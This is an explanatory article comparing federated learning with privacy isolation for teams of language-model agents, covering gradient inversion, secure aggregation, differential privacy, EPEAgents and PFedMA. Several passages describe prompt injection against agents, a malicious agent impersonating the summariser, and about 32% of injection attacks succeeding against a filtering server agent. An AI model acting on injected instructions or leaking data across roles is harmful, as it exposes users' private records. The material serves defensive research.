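# Federated-learning ideas for isolating agents in multi-agent language-model systems: what transfers and what does not

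## Federated learning and teams of language-model agents

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties, while each party keeps its own records. A coordinating server sends out the current model, and each participant trains it for a while on local data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term at Google in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind mobile phones, which hold photographs and typed messages that are useful for training but highly private. They called the participants clients, a word that now also covers hospitals, banks and any other participant that holds private data.

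Google and Apple were both using federated learning in their phone keyboards by 2019, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the standard survey of the field. The survey covers fleets of phones, which can number in the billions, and "cross-silo" projects, in which between two and a hundred organisations train a model together because confidentiality or the law prevents them from pooling their data. A single company can be in the same position if it cannot combine records from different regions.

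Since 2025, several research groups have borrowed ideas from federated learning to keep language-model agents from seeing one another's private data while they work together. An agent here is a language model that has a role, a memory and a set of tools, and acts over several steps to finish a task. Agents in a team send each other text, which can reveal a customer's salary or a patient's diagnosis to an agent that doesn't need it. Federated learning is an obvious source of remedies because its researchers have spent ten years studying how parties can cooperate without showing each other their data.

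### One round of federated averaging

The basic algorithm, federated averaging, runs in rounds. A model's parameters, a long list of numbers, contain everything it has learned. All the clients in a round start with the same parameters.

1. The server picks some clients and sends them the current parameters. This is the broadcast.
2. Each client trains its copy on its own records, usually in several passes, moving every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the model's error.
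3. Each client subtracts the parameters it received from the ones it ended with. The difference is its update, which it uploads along with the number of records it trained on.
4. The server takes a weighted mean of the updates, in which clients with more records count for more, and adds it to the old parameters.

Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz (2023), in *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, write the last step in terms of updates. In slightly simpler notation it is

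w(new) = w(old) + Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Δₖ

where w stands for the parameters, Δₖ is the update from client k, nₖ is the number of records that client holds, and n is the total across all clients in the round. Suppose a client with 100 records sends an update of 0.4 for some parameter, and a client with 300 records sends 0.0. Their weights are 100/400 and 300/400, so the shared update is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.0 = 0.1. If the parameter stood at 2.0, it moves to 2.1. An unweighted mean would have moved it to 2.2.

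Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks may not give a useful model unless they start from the same parameters, which the broadcast ensures. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of digit-recognition networks on separate sets of 600 images and then averaged them. The average was a bad model when the two networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either network alone. Letting clients do more local training between uploads also cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100 compared with uploading after every step, which matters when the clients are phones on slow connections. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical phone application uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days.

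### What an update gives away

The original case for privacy rested on data minimisation, which means giving each party only the data its task requires. An update can never contain more information about a person than the raw records it came from, it usually contains much less, and the server can discard it after use. But McMahan and his co-authors acknowledged from the start that clients still had to trust the server to some degree. For example, in a simple model with separate parameters for each word, only the words a person has typed produce non-zero entries in the update, so anyone who sees the update can work out which words that person used. The 2019 survey made the more general point that keeping data local does not by itself provide a formal guarantee of privacy.

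*Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) showed that an attacker could go further and reconstruct a client's private training data from its gradient. A gradient is the list of numbers that records how the model's error would change if each parameter moved slightly. After a single training step, a client's update is the gradient multiplied by a step size. The attacker, who knows the model and has seen the client's gradient ∇W, starts with a random input x′ and computes the gradient ∇W′ it would produce. He then adjusts x′ to reduce the squared distance between the two gradients, ‖∇W′ − ∇W‖², and repeats. As the gradients converge, x′ usually turns into the private input. The method recovered photographs almost pixel for pixel. With BERT, a language model from Google, it started from random word fragments and recovered most of three sentences from a conference website after thirty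 iterations.

These attacks are called gradient inversion. Text was at first harder to recover than images, because words are discrete and a nearly right word can be useless, but that gap has largely closed. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026) reports that recent attacks recover text near-perfectly in some cases.

Most of this research assumes an honest-but-curious server, meaning that its operator follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn private facts from the data the server receives. This is a weak attacker, so failing against it is a serious flaw in a defence. Other clients seemed less dangerous because they see the model only after the server has averaged everyone's updates, which blurs individual sentences together. The best earlier attack on text stopped working once the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the average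 approached the width of the model's internal vectors.

*Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, November 2026) got past that limit. The attacker is an ordinary client that compares the model before and after a round to work out the average gradient, then subtracts its own contribution to get the average for the other clients. It generates candidate sentences, keeps those whose gradients appear in that average, and subtracts those gradients too, which makes the remaining sentences easier to find. In one test on a small language model, with 128 private sentences from four other clients, the first pass found 51 sentences and seven more passes found another 49, all word for word. At best, the attack recovered 80.2% of sentences exactly from averages that held more tokens than earlier attacks could handle. Three of those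 earlier attacks, including *SOMP* (2026), recovered no exact sentences in the same settings.

The full attack works only on one family of model architectures, and recovery falls towards zero as the average includes much more text. Still, the attack shows that averaging alone does not reliably protect clients from each other.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is one of two additions to the basic method that have become standard. The server needs only the sum of the updates, so it doesn't have to see individual ones. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) designed a protocol that hides each update with masks that cancel when the updates are added, so the server receives only the sum.

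In an example with three clients, A, B and C hold the private values 3, 5 and 2, and all arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 110 becomes 10. Each pair of clients privately agrees on a random number between 0 and 99, which one member adds to its value and the other subtracts. Here, A and B agree on 40, A and C on 15, and B and C on 70.

| Client | Private value | Masks | Number sent to the server |
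|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | + 40 + 15 | 58 |
| B | 5 | − 40 + 70 | 35 |
| C | 2 | − 15 − 70 | 17 (that is, −83 + 100) |

The server adds 58, 35 and 17, gets 110, and wraps it to 10, which is 3 + 5 + 2. The masks cancel because each was added once and subtracted once. The server can't infer a client's private value from that client's number alone, because the masks are random and A was equally likely to send 58 whatever its private value. Three is the smallest useful number of clients, because with two, either could subtract its own value from the sum to get the other's.

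A weighted mean needs only one more sum. Each client multiplies its update by its record count, then masks both the product and the count. In the earlier example, the server would learn the totals 40 and 400 and divide them to get 0.1, without finding out which client had pushed the parameter up.

Phones can drop out partway through. If C does so after agreeing on its masks, 15 and 70 no longer cancel and the sum is meaningless. Bonawitz and his co-authors have each client split the secrets behind its masks into shares and distribute them among the other clients, so that a large enough group of remaining clients can help the server remove the leftover masks. Each client also adds a private mask to its value, which protects the value if the client's message is late. For about a thousand clients, each sending about a million numbers, they report 1.73 times the traffic of sending the vectors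 without masks. Rebuilding masks is slow when there are many clients, and *LightSecAgg* (2021) treats this as the main bottleneck. Cancelling masks are still used, though, and *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) applies them to recordings of patients' brain activity.

Secure aggregation hides each client's contribution, but the sum itself can still reveal information. Two attacks used such information, and neither required anyone to break the protocol. The client in the November 2026 attack worked from an average, so masking the updates on their way to the server would not have stopped it. Kerkouche and his co-authors instead exploited changes in the set of clients from round to round. If the server sees one total that includes a client and another that doesn't, it can learn something about that client from the difference. With enough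 rounds, the totals form a system of linear equations, which they used to infer whether a particular client's training data included a particular record.

### Differential privacy and clipping

Differential privacy deals with the result itself. It is a mathematical limit on how much any one participant can affect what an observer sees. Let M be a procedure with some randomness in it, such as a training run that ends by publishing a model. Let D and D′ be two collections of data that are identical except that one of them includes all the records of some client and the other includes none of them. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

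Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. At ε = 0.1, no outcome can be more than about 1.11 times as likely with a client's data as without it, so an observer learns almost nothing about whether the client took part, whatever else the observer knows. At ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, and at ε = 5 it is 148, which gives little protection in the worst case. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for the bound to fail, and researchers normally set it below one divided by the number of participants.

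To get such a guarantee one adds random noise, and to know how much noise is enough one has to know the most that a single client could change the result. For neural networks no such maximum exists in advance, since unusual data can produce an enormous update. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, impose one by clipping. They fix a bound S on the length of an update, where length means the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and shrink any update that exceeds it:

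clipped Δ = Δ · min(1, S / ‖Δ‖)

With S = 0.2, the update of 0.4 from the example becomes 0.2, and an update of 0.1 would stay as it is. A client's clipped update is never longer than S, however many records the client holds and whatever they contain. The server then averages the clipped updates and adds Gaussian noise in proportion to the largest change one client could make.

Clipping without the noise gives no such guarantee. In the test with 128 sentences, Shrikanth and colleagues still recovered 100 after clipping, but none once they added noise, at any level they tried. However, Zhu and his co-authors found that noise strong enough to stop their attack on images also cut an image classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to about 45%.

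Privacy losses also build up, because each round releases more information about the same people. The simplest rule is to add the epsilons, so ten rounds at ε = 0.5 come to at most ε = 5. More careful accounting gives lower totals, especially when each round uses a small random sample of clients, since most people's data are then not used in most rounds. The 2017 paper gives figures for a million users and a fixed level of noise. With 1,000 users per round, ε is 1.17 after one round and 1.39 after ten thousand. With 10,000 users per round, ε is 1.73 after one round, 8.49 after ten thousand, and 187 after a million, which is no practical protection.

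Differential privacy reduces accuracy much less when there are many participants. Using data from 763,430 users, McMahan, Ramage and their co-authors trained a next-word predictor with ε = 4.6 that matched the 17.5% accuracy of one trained without differential privacy. However, they had to process about 5,000 users per round instead of 100, which took about 60 times as much computation. Kerkouche and colleagues point out that a consortium of a few companies usually has too few clients to average the noise away, and that many companies avoid differential privacy for this reason.

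Either the server or the clients can add the noise that differential privacy requires. If the server adds it, the clients must trust the server with their raw updates. If every client adds enough to protect itself alone, the total noise is far larger and makes the model less accurate. As a compromise, each client can add a little noise while secure aggregation hides the individual updates, so that only the sum needs enough noise to protect the clients. NIST, the US standards agency, regards differential privacy as a relatively mature technology that large companies and the Census Bureau already use, but one that still lacks standards for judging vendors' claims.

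### How a team of agents works

Federated learning changes a model's parameters, while a team of language-model agents normally works in text and leaves the parameters unchanged. *Privacy-Enhancing Paradigms within Federated Multi-Agent Systems* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a language model with a role and a memory. The role is a written instruction such as "assess the investment risk for this client", and the memory stores earlier results, documents and conversations.

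At each step, a program assembles the agent's context, which is the text the model bases its next output on. It contains the agent's role, the task, messages from other agents, and anything the program has retrieved from memory as relevant. The model's output may be a message to another agent, a call to a tool such as a database, or part of the answer. Shi and her co-authors draw the team as a network, with arrows for messages sent within a round of work or from one round to the next. An orchestrator, which may be an ordinary program or another agent, assigns the work and combines the answers. It might count votes on a multiple-choice question, while a summarising agent usually writes the final text for an open question.

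In a team of agents that handles mortgage applications, one agent might check payslips and bank statements, another value the property, and a third draft the offer letter. The valuation agent needs an address and a floor plan, while the drafting agent needs a name, an amount and an interest rate. In a conventional design, however, all the agents draw on the same pool of documents, and the server keeps a record of their exchanges that any agent can later search for passages. Information about the applicant's overdraft can therefore enter the valuation agent's context through a message or the shared memory, and then appear in anything that agent writes.

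Designers want isolation between agents for security and because data minimisation is good practice and often a legal duty. Any agent that reads outside material is exposed to prompt injection, in which text in a web page or document makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of its own. The attacker can then make the agent leak data, but only data it has access to. The agent at the end of the chain needs particular care because it receives the other agents' results, and Shi and her co-authors warn that a malicious agent could pose as the summariser to collect them. However, agents work in teams so that they can use one another's findings, and a filter that removes too much will make the team's answers worse.

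### One company or several

"Isolation" covers two different situations. Inside one company, a single operator runs all the agents, the orchestrator and the logs, so it can already see everything and nobody needs to hide data from it. The aim is to stop an agent, and the employee or customer it serves, from receiving records meant for someone else. A trusted server that checks every message is reasonable here, and much of the problem is access control.

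Between separate organisations there may be no such server. Two hospitals or competing banks would each run their own agents, and each would have to ask who operates the orchestrator and what that operator could learn from the traffic. An honest-but-curious server and a cheating partner are then both serious worries. The organisations also have more than personal data to protect. Yang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Agent Optimization*, note that a company's agents pick up business rules, internal workflows and ways of using proprietary tools, mixed in with customer records. They add that an organisation has a reason to join only if its own agents do better with the collaboration than without it, a condition that matters little inside one firm.

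Much of the confusion in this area probably comes from describing systems designed for a single company in terms that suit a consortium.

### The proposed correspondence

Shi and her co-authors proposed the term "federated multi-agent system" in March 2025 for agents that cooperate without directly sharing confidential information. The term is based on a comparison that matches each part of federated learning with a part of an agent team.

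| Federated learning | Team of agents | How the two differ |
|---|---|---|
| Client | Agent | A client trains a model; an agent uses one to carry out a task |
| Dataset | Memory | A dataset supplies training examples; a memory supplies text for the agent's context and grows as the agent works |
| Update | Message | An update is a list of numbers of fixed length; a message is usually text of any length |
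| Server | Orchestrator | The server adds up updates; the orchestrator assigns work and decides what each agent receives |
| Averaging | Synthesis | Averaging follows a formula; synthesis is a vote or a newly written answer |

The first row is slightly imprecise because a hospital that takes part as one client may run a dozen agents. The privacy boundary may then lie around the hospital or around each agent, depending on which parties are not trusted.

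Researchers who compare federated learning with agent teams acknowledge that the two differ. Shi and her co-authors write that federated learning protects training data, whereas an agent team has to protect private facts throughout a live conversation. Yang and colleagues make a more formal comparison, for agents that improve over many tasks. They divide what an agent can share into five parts: its policy (how it chooses actions), memory, tools, methods of evaluation, and explicit knowledge such as rules and skills. Federated averaging is the special case in which the policy part holds a change in parameters, the other four parts are empty, and the server takes the weighted mean. When the other parts contain text, the server cannot average them and needs another way to merge them. Yang and colleagues also observe that an attacker has to invert a parameter update to recover a record from it,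 while a readable document may contain one verbatim.

Researchers have tried to carry five ideas across from one column of the table to the other:

- Data locality, the property that raw records never leave the system of the party that holds them. An agent would answer questions about its records without handing them over, and the difficulty is how much the answers give away.
- Filtered updates. Federated learning aims to send only what training requires. Among agents the equivalent is a filter, meaning a rule, program or model that removes private content from a message before the receiver sees it.
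- Noise and hidden sums, that is, differential privacy and secure aggregation for what agents report. Both were designed for numbers, so a designer must first decide what to count or add.
- Robust aggregation, which combines contributions so that a minority of faulty or hostile ones cannot move the result far.
- Shared learning, in which agents benefit from one another's experience without exchanging their trajectories, the full records of their steps with every tool call and result. They might send updates to a model, as in ordinary federated learning, or lessons written in plain language.

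## EPEAgents: one trusted server filters what each agent sees

The March 2025 paper that introduced the term "federated multi-agent system" also proposed a way to build one, called EPEAgents (Embedded Privacy-Enhancing Agents). Shi and colleagues put a language model on a trusted server that decides which parts of a user's data each agent may see. This is a simple version of the filtered-updates idea, and in their tests it made agents far more likely to refuse questions about data outside their role. But the server still sees all the data, which federated learning was meant to avoid.

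### Three differences from federated learning

Shi and colleagues name three differences between their setting and federated learning. The agents work together on a task in real time instead of training a shared model. They divide the work and send each other messages instead of model updates. The agents' private facts also need protection throughout the task, not only as training data.

These differences make it harder to decide in advance what may leave a participant. What an agent needs to know depends on its role and can change as the work proceeds, as can the set of agents it talks to. Shi and colleagues argue that existing privacy tools handle this poorly. They say some uses of differential privacy assume that an agent's memory has a regular structure, which it often lacks, and that the level of protection is hard to control. Cryptographic methods tend to be slow. One such method, PRAG,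 lets several parties search documents without revealing them to each other, but it covers only the search step and can't adjust to agents with different needs. Training the agents' models, as federated learning does, would take too much computing power.

EPEAgents keeps federated learning's isolation. Everything goes through the server, so agents don't write to each other or search the shared records directly. The paper tests this design only against a team with no protection, so it has no measurements to support its case against the other tools.

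### How the filter works

The model on the server is itself an agent, whose job is to filter and forward. A task runs as follows:

1. Every agent receives the task and sends the server agent a description of its own responsibilities.
2. The server agent, which holds the user's complete profile, compares each field of the profile with each description.
3. It sends each agent the fields that match its role and withholds the rest.
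4. The agents' intermediate answers also go to the server agent, which filters them before any other agent can read them. It does the same with anything an agent retrieves from shared memory.
5. If an agent turns out to need a field that the server agent withheld, a trusted third party can ask the user to grant access.

In slightly simplified notation, the rule in step 3 is

server → agent i: field F if Rᵢ ~ F, and nothing otherwise

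where Rᵢ is the role of agent i and ~ means "matches". There is no formula behind the ~ sign. A general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-o1 reads the two descriptions and makes a judgement. Differential privacy sets a limit on what an observer can learn, but here the protection is only as good as the model's judgement.

The paper's main example is a team of agents that manages investments. A market-data agent gathers news and prices, a risk-assessment agent works out which investments suit the client, and a transaction agent makes the final trades. The profile contains a field called "investment goals", which only the first two agents may see. GPT-o1 helped write these permissions, and its stated rationale was that someone saving for retirement needs different market information from a short-term speculator and can bear a different amount of risk.

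Even this small example is debatable, because Shi and colleagues describe the transaction agent as making trades that fit the user's preferences, and investment goals seem relevant to that. The agent can also infer much about those goals from the advice it receives. If the risk agent recommends a slow, steady mix of funds to hold for thirty years, the user is probably saving for retirement. A filter can withhold the investment goals themselves, but removing every hint of them from the advice would make the advice useless.

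Step 4 is needed because the last agent in a chain collects the other agents' results. In one test without the filter, that agent's answer revealed the user's name and cholesterol level. Step 5 deals with the opposite mistake, withholding too much. For example, an agent that arranges a delivery of medicine needs the patient's home address, but the server agent often can't tell this from the task. The delivery agent therefore sends its request for the address to the user without going through the server agent.

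### The test and its results

Shi and colleagues had no real profiles to use, so GPT-o1 wrote 25 synthetic ones, each with 11 fields. It also drafted the questions, which several models then answered independently. A majority vote or a person settled disagreements. The finance team had the three agents described above. The medical team had one agent for diagnosis, one for recommending treatment and one for managing medication. Each team had a single server agent in the main experiment and was compared with a conventional team without one.

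Each of the 21,750 test samples paired a profile with a question. The profiles described only 25 invented people, so each profile appeared in 870 samples on average.

The utility score is the percentage of ordinary multiple-choice questions about a user that the team answered correctly. The privacy score comes from a different set of questions, which ask an agent about a field it isn't supposed to see:

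privacy score = expected refusals / privacy questions

For multiple-choice questions, the expected answer is an option labelled "Refuse to answer". For open-ended questions, it is a fixed sentence saying that the agent has no authority to access the information. Suppose a question asks the transaction agent whether a client is investing for retirement or for a house. The agent scores a point if it refuses and nothing if it picks a goal, even the wrong one.

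The table gives the multiple-choice results, in per cent, without the filter and then with it.

| Model | Privacy, finance | Privacy, medicine | Utility, finance | Utility, medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o1 | 15.89 → 97.62 | 14.57 → 95.43 | 95.12 → 96.61 | 89.83 → 91.89 |
| Claude-3.5 | 13.68 → 85.64 | 12.26 → 84.28 | 86.28 → 86.89 | 84.69 → 85.59 |
| GPT-4o | 11.24 → 75.27 | 8.73 → 76.47 | 80.67 → 81.64 | 74.67 → 75.38 |
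| GPT-3.5-turbo | 12.38 → 71.26 | 7.89 → 69.37 | 70.35 → 69.82 | 68.57 → 68.78 |
| Gemini-1.5-pro | 13.33 → 65.71 | 10.57 → 67.28 | 68.25 → 68.74 | 62.72 → 63.43 |
| Gemini-1.5 | 11.68 → 55.69 | 8.23 → 56.49 | 60.78 → 61.16 | 59.22 → 58.76 |

Every team scored poorly on privacy without the filter, and using a better model barely helped. Adding the filter raised privacy scores by 44 to 82 percentage points, and the strongest models gained most. Results on open-ended questions were similar, with scores between 56% and 96% with the filter.

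Utility changed by about two points at most, and usually went up. Shi and colleagues credit the larger gain with GPT-o1 to more precise filtering, but the changes are small and reported without error bars, so the safer conclusion is that the filter did no visible harm. The questions may also have been an easy test of the filter, because each one concerns a single field of the profile, and a filter is most likely to do damage when an answer depends on combining information from several agents.

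The privacy score depended mostly on which model served as the filter. When the researchers kept GPT-o1 for the three working agents but used Gemini-1.5 as the filter, the score fell from 97.62% to 58.67%. A team that used Gemini-1.5 throughout had scored 55.69% in finance. Upgrading the three working agents therefore added about three points, and upgrading the filter as well added another 39. The researchers also report that a strong filter gives good scores even when the working agents are weak.

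Adding more server agents helped much less than using a better one. With Gemini-1.5, it raised the privacy score by at most 6.29 points, and with Claude-3.5 the score tended to fall. All six models predate 2025. Current models would probably do better on the same test, since the quality of the filter mattered so much.

Shi and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a workshop of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, in summer 2025. The poster's abstract is essentially the March abstract without the promise to release the code, and it reports no new results.

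### What the privacy score measures

A score of 97.62% means that agents refused 97.62% of direct questions about forbidden fields. This is related to the share of private data that stayed private, but the two can differ in several ways.

The instructions to the diagnosis agent list three reasons to refuse: the question involves sensitive data that it isn't explicitly permitted to use, it lacks access to some fields, or it doesn't have enough information for a sound medical decision. An agent that never received the field should therefore refuse because it doesn't know the answer, which makes the score a reasonable indication of whether the filter withheld the field. The score is less informative about agents that did receive the field, because an agent can refuse to discuss a patient's diagnosis when asked and still mention it in a message to another agent. The score doesn't count private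 facts in messages, where a team of agents would most naturally leak them.

The score can also be too harsh. An agent that lacks the field but guesses an answer counts as a privacy failure, although it has revealed nothing. An agent that declines an open-ended question in its own words also fails, because the scoring requires an exact match. Weak models probably lost some points in these ways, but this is unlikely to explain most of the gap between models, since GPT-o1 agents behind a Gemini-1.5 filter scored nearly as badly as Gemini-1.5 agents.

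The labels that define which agent may see which field pose a deeper problem. Language models produced these too, with some human review, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the right answer may depend on what users want. They also describe the filter in two ways. In one, the server agent compares fields with the agents' descriptions of themselves. In the other, it removes or obscures fields that lack the right label. If the server agent could read the labels, the test measured how well it follows a list of permissions, because the same labels determined the correct answers. If it couldn't, the test measured how closely its judgement agreed with that of the models that wrote the labels, which would have given GPT-o1 an advantage because it helped write them.

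The results also depended on what the models themselves treated as private. They refused questions about annual income, which most people consider sensitive, more often than questions about other fields, and this was especially true of Claude-3.5 and GPT-o1. A filter with this tendency would be weakest on facts that look harmless but are not, such as a postcode or a pharmacy's opening hours.

The main test of EPEAgents used only questions, with no attacker. *PFedMA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) later tested EPEAgents against prompt injection, and about 32% of the attacks succeeded.

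### The server that sees everything

An honest-but-curious server in federated learning has to reconstruct a person's records from updates or their sum. In EPEAgents, the server agent receives the complete user profile, and Shi and colleagues define its memory as the combined memories of all the agents, so whoever runs the server can read both directly.

Secure aggregation would not fix this. It lets a server add up numbers that it can't read, but a language model has to read a message to judge whether it is relevant to an agent's role. The server therefore needs the plain text as long as the filter runs there.

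"Federated" is therefore a loose term for EPEAgents. Li and colleagues credit Shi's paper with the idea of a federated multi-agent system, but they describe such a system as one in which agents reason over locally held data and nobody gathers the raw data in one place. EPEAgents doesn't meet that description. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FedKDD/FedMAS 2026*, use "FedMAS" differently, for a workshop on federated learning for multi-agent systems, including those used in autonomous driving and smart logistics, where agents do train shared models.

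The best defence of the design is that it protects agents from one another and was never meant to protect anyone from the server. This seems right and fits the experiment, in which a single server held every profile. The design suits a single company, such as a bank that runs all its own agents and already stores its customers' profiles.

But if the setting is one company, the filter should be compared with ordinary access control. Eleven fields and three agents make 33 yes-or-no decisions. An employee could write these into a table once, and a database would then apply them every time without the errors that a language model makes. The filter is worth having where no such table is possible, because roles change or because private facts are mixed into free text. *SRPG* (2025), a later system for tutoring, deals with the second case, where a student types personal details into the same message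 as a maths question and there is no separate field to withhold. *SRPG* describes EPEAgents as a tool that compares role descriptions with data fields. Step 4 of EPEAgents, which filters intermediate answers, is meant to handle free text as well, but the published scores don't separate its effect from that of withholding fields.

Even for one company, the server agent is a security risk, because it gathers everything the other agents have learned in one place and reads text that any of them may have picked up from outside. An attacker only needs to mislead the server agent, not the agents it filters for.

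The defence no longer works between organisations. Shi and colleagues suggest that the shared records could be patient databases at different hospitals, with a search protocol added to find the relevant entries, but they do not pursue this case. Each hospital would have to let an outside operator read its agents' intermediate answers.

### What a central filter can do that local ones cannot

There is still a good argument for one filter that sees the whole team, because some leaks can't be detected from a single message. *Judging Before Propagation* (Wu, Delattre and Cao, 2026) gives the example of an agent that sends details of a medical appointment to a scheduling service. This may be acceptable by itself. But the service may already hold other facts that, together with the appointment, reveal the patient's condition, and it may pass what it knows to a notification agent that an attacker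 controls.

The matching rule in EPEAgents considers one field and one role at a time and ignores what information the agent already has. Routing every intermediate answer through the server lets the filter block a fact at each step, but only if the filter can detect the fact when it is reworded.

Wu and colleagues also rely on a trusted central judge, but they give it a record of what each agent has received and a map of where information will go next. In the stricter of its two modes, the judge blocks an item if any agent further along the planned route shouldn't have it. In the other mode, it lets the item travel as far along the route as is allowed, then removes it from later messages. They tested this on 144 synthetic cases with four agents each, one or two of them controlled by an attacker. Compared with a judge that had a record of what the recipient had already received but didn't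 check later steps in the route, theirs cut unauthorised disclosures by 85.8% to 94.1% and kept 93.6% to 96.1% of the accuracy on the task. They did not test EPEAgents, and they assume that the route stays the same during a task and that agents can't communicate through hidden channels. Still, the result suggests that a trusted server can make much better use of what it sees than matching fields to roles.

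The alternative is to filter data before they reach the server. *Value-Preserving Architectures for Agentic AI Systems* (Pesare, Hose and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a coordinator sends requests to separate agents for, say, medical and financial records, but never receives the records themselves. The agents cannot communicate directly with each other, and each makes its answer less precise before sending it, for instance by replacing an exact income with a range. If a patient asks for a treatment for high blood pressure that she can afford, the medical agent reports on treatments and the financial agent describes her budget in general terms. The coordinator then presents both results.

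This is much closer to federated learning, because the raw records stay where they are. But it is only a proposal, which Pesare and colleagues illustrate with scenarios instead of measuring leakage. Without EPEAgents' central server, the financial agent can't see what the medical agent has already sent the coordinator, so it is poorly placed to detect facts that reveal more in combination. And if the quality of the filter matters as much as it did in the EPEAgents experiment, every participant will need a good filter, whereas EPEAgents needed only one for the whole team.

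## PFedMA: each client filters its own answers

In PFedMA, which Li and colleagues published in October 2026, each client answers from its own records and filters out private details before it sends anything, so the raw records never reach the server. Like most researchers in federated learning, Li and colleagues assume an honest-but-curious server, whereas EPEAgents relies on one that every participant trusts. PFedMA leaked less than the other systems in their tests, but an observer could still infer at least one private fact in about a quarter of the sensitive cases.

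### Fed-ICL, the precursor

PFedMA's closest precursor is Fed-ICL, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) described in *Federated In-Context Learning*. In-context learning means putting worked examples into a model's context so that it imitates them, without changing its parameters. For instance, a model that sorts insurance claims usually does better if its context includes ten claims that an expert has sorted.

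Good examples for prompts are scarce, and many are stored on clients' devices. Gathering them into one long prompt on a server would require clients to share their raw data. In Fed-ICL, the server sends out a question, and each client's model answers it with the client's own examples in its context. The server combines the answers and uses the result to start another round. Clients never send model parameters, which would take a lot of bandwidth for a large language model. Wang and colleagues prove that the method converges and report strong results on standard question-answering tests.

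However, the clients' answers are ordinary text and may repeat private facts from the examples. In *FERA* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a successor by several of the same researchers, clients send their reasoning as well as their answers, and reviewers objected that the reasoning could reveal client data. The researchers agreed that they offered only data locality, with no formal guarantee. Their check for leaks mainly caught explicit identifiers such as names, and could miss a sensitive fact or an example that someone could reconstruct. One remedy they suggested was to filter the text before it leaves the client, as PFedMA does.

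### One round of PFedMA

Each client holds a private dataset, a store of past experience and its own privacy rules. The server holds a shared set of rules and a record of how each client has performed. A round has six steps:

1. The server applies the shared rules to the question. This can't hide the question from the server, but it keeps clients from learning details they don't need, such as a patient's exact age.
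2. The server matches the question to a domain of knowledge, and the orchestrator picks some of that domain's clients by their past capability and reliability.
3. Each client answers from its own data in a fixed format: a conclusion, the claims behind it, and the evidence for each claim.
4. The client applies its own privacy rules to the answer and uploads the result. A rule names a category of information and tells the client's model either to replace it with a placeholder or to make it vaguer.
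5. The server scores each answer for signs of trouble and drops the worst.
6. The orchestrator merges the remaining answers with the results of earlier rounds. It then either stops or rewrites the question to focus on what is still unresolved.

Li and colleagues illustrate the format with an exam question about a man with bladder cancer who develops ringing in his ears after chemotherapy. The filter replaces his age, his sex, the dates and the measured hearing loss with placeholders. The client concludes that the drug works by cross-linking DNA and cites the type of cancer and the first course of chemotherapy as evidence, so the diagnosis and treatment reach the server. A stricter rule that hid them would have reduced accuracy, because they are the main clues to the answer.

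The score in step 5 is

risk = I + E + 0.3 · C

where each part runs from 0 to 1. I measures suspicious intent, such as an attempt to override instructions or claim false authority. E measures how poorly the evidence supports the claims, and C how far the conclusion departs from those of the other clients. C has a small weight because a client that disagrees with everyone may be right. Suppose a lone dissenter with good evidence has I = 0.1, E = 0.2 and C = 0.9. Its risk is 0.57. An answer that agrees with the others but contains an order to ignore them might have I = 0.9, E = 0.4 and C = 0.1, for a risk of 1.33.

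The client's reliability record is the average of these scores over all its past answers, including rejected ones. Its capability record gives credit when an accepted answer improves on the client's previous accepted answer, so a consistently excellent client earns nothing, while one that starts badly can build up credit. Li and colleagues trained the orchestrator, a small language model, by reinforcement learning to get better answers from fewer and safer clients, and it may learn to allow for this.

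### How clients share privacy rules

PFedMA also shares knowledge about privacy among clients, much as federated learning shares knowledge about a task. When a client finds private information that none of its rules cover, its model writes a new rule. The original rule stays on the device, and the client sends the server a generalised copy. For example, a clinic with a rule about one trial drug might send the server a rule about experimental treatments.

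The server then looks for agreement. It turns each copy into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treats two copies as equivalent if their cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, is at least 0.9. The support for a copy is

support = equivalent copies from other clients / (all copies − 1)

Suppose five copies arrive, three about experimental treatments and two about salaries. Each treatment copy has support of 2/4, or 0.5, and each salary copy has 1/4, or 0.25, so the server adopts the rule about experimental treatments and leaves out the one about salaries. Only clients whose answers passed the risk check can propose rules, and none can propose the same rule twice in a round. But if only one copy arrives, the server accepts it with no support.

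Shared rules go back to the clients, which don't have to use them. A client compares each one with its own rule on the same subject, using the score

score = relevance + (times it worked − times it conflicted) / times it applied

where relevance runs from 0 to 1 and measures how closely the rule matches the client's past experience. A conflict means that the rule clashed with the client's own policy or with the needs of the task. Take a local rule with relevance 0.8 that has applied ten times, worked seven times and conflicted twice. It scores 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3. A new shared rule has no history at the client, so its score is its relevance alone, at most 1, and the client keeps its own rule. If the local rule had worked three times and conflicted four times, it would score 0.7 and could lose to the newcomer. Shared rules therefore mostly fill gaps and replace local rules that work badly.

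Finally, clients report how often each shared rule applied, worked and conflicted, and the server uses these counts to choose between shared rules that contradict each other. Li and colleagues found that the rules covered more kinds of private information as the rounds went on. Full sharing did better than fixed rules, rules that clients updated only for themselves, or one-way sharing.

### Comparison with personalised federated learning

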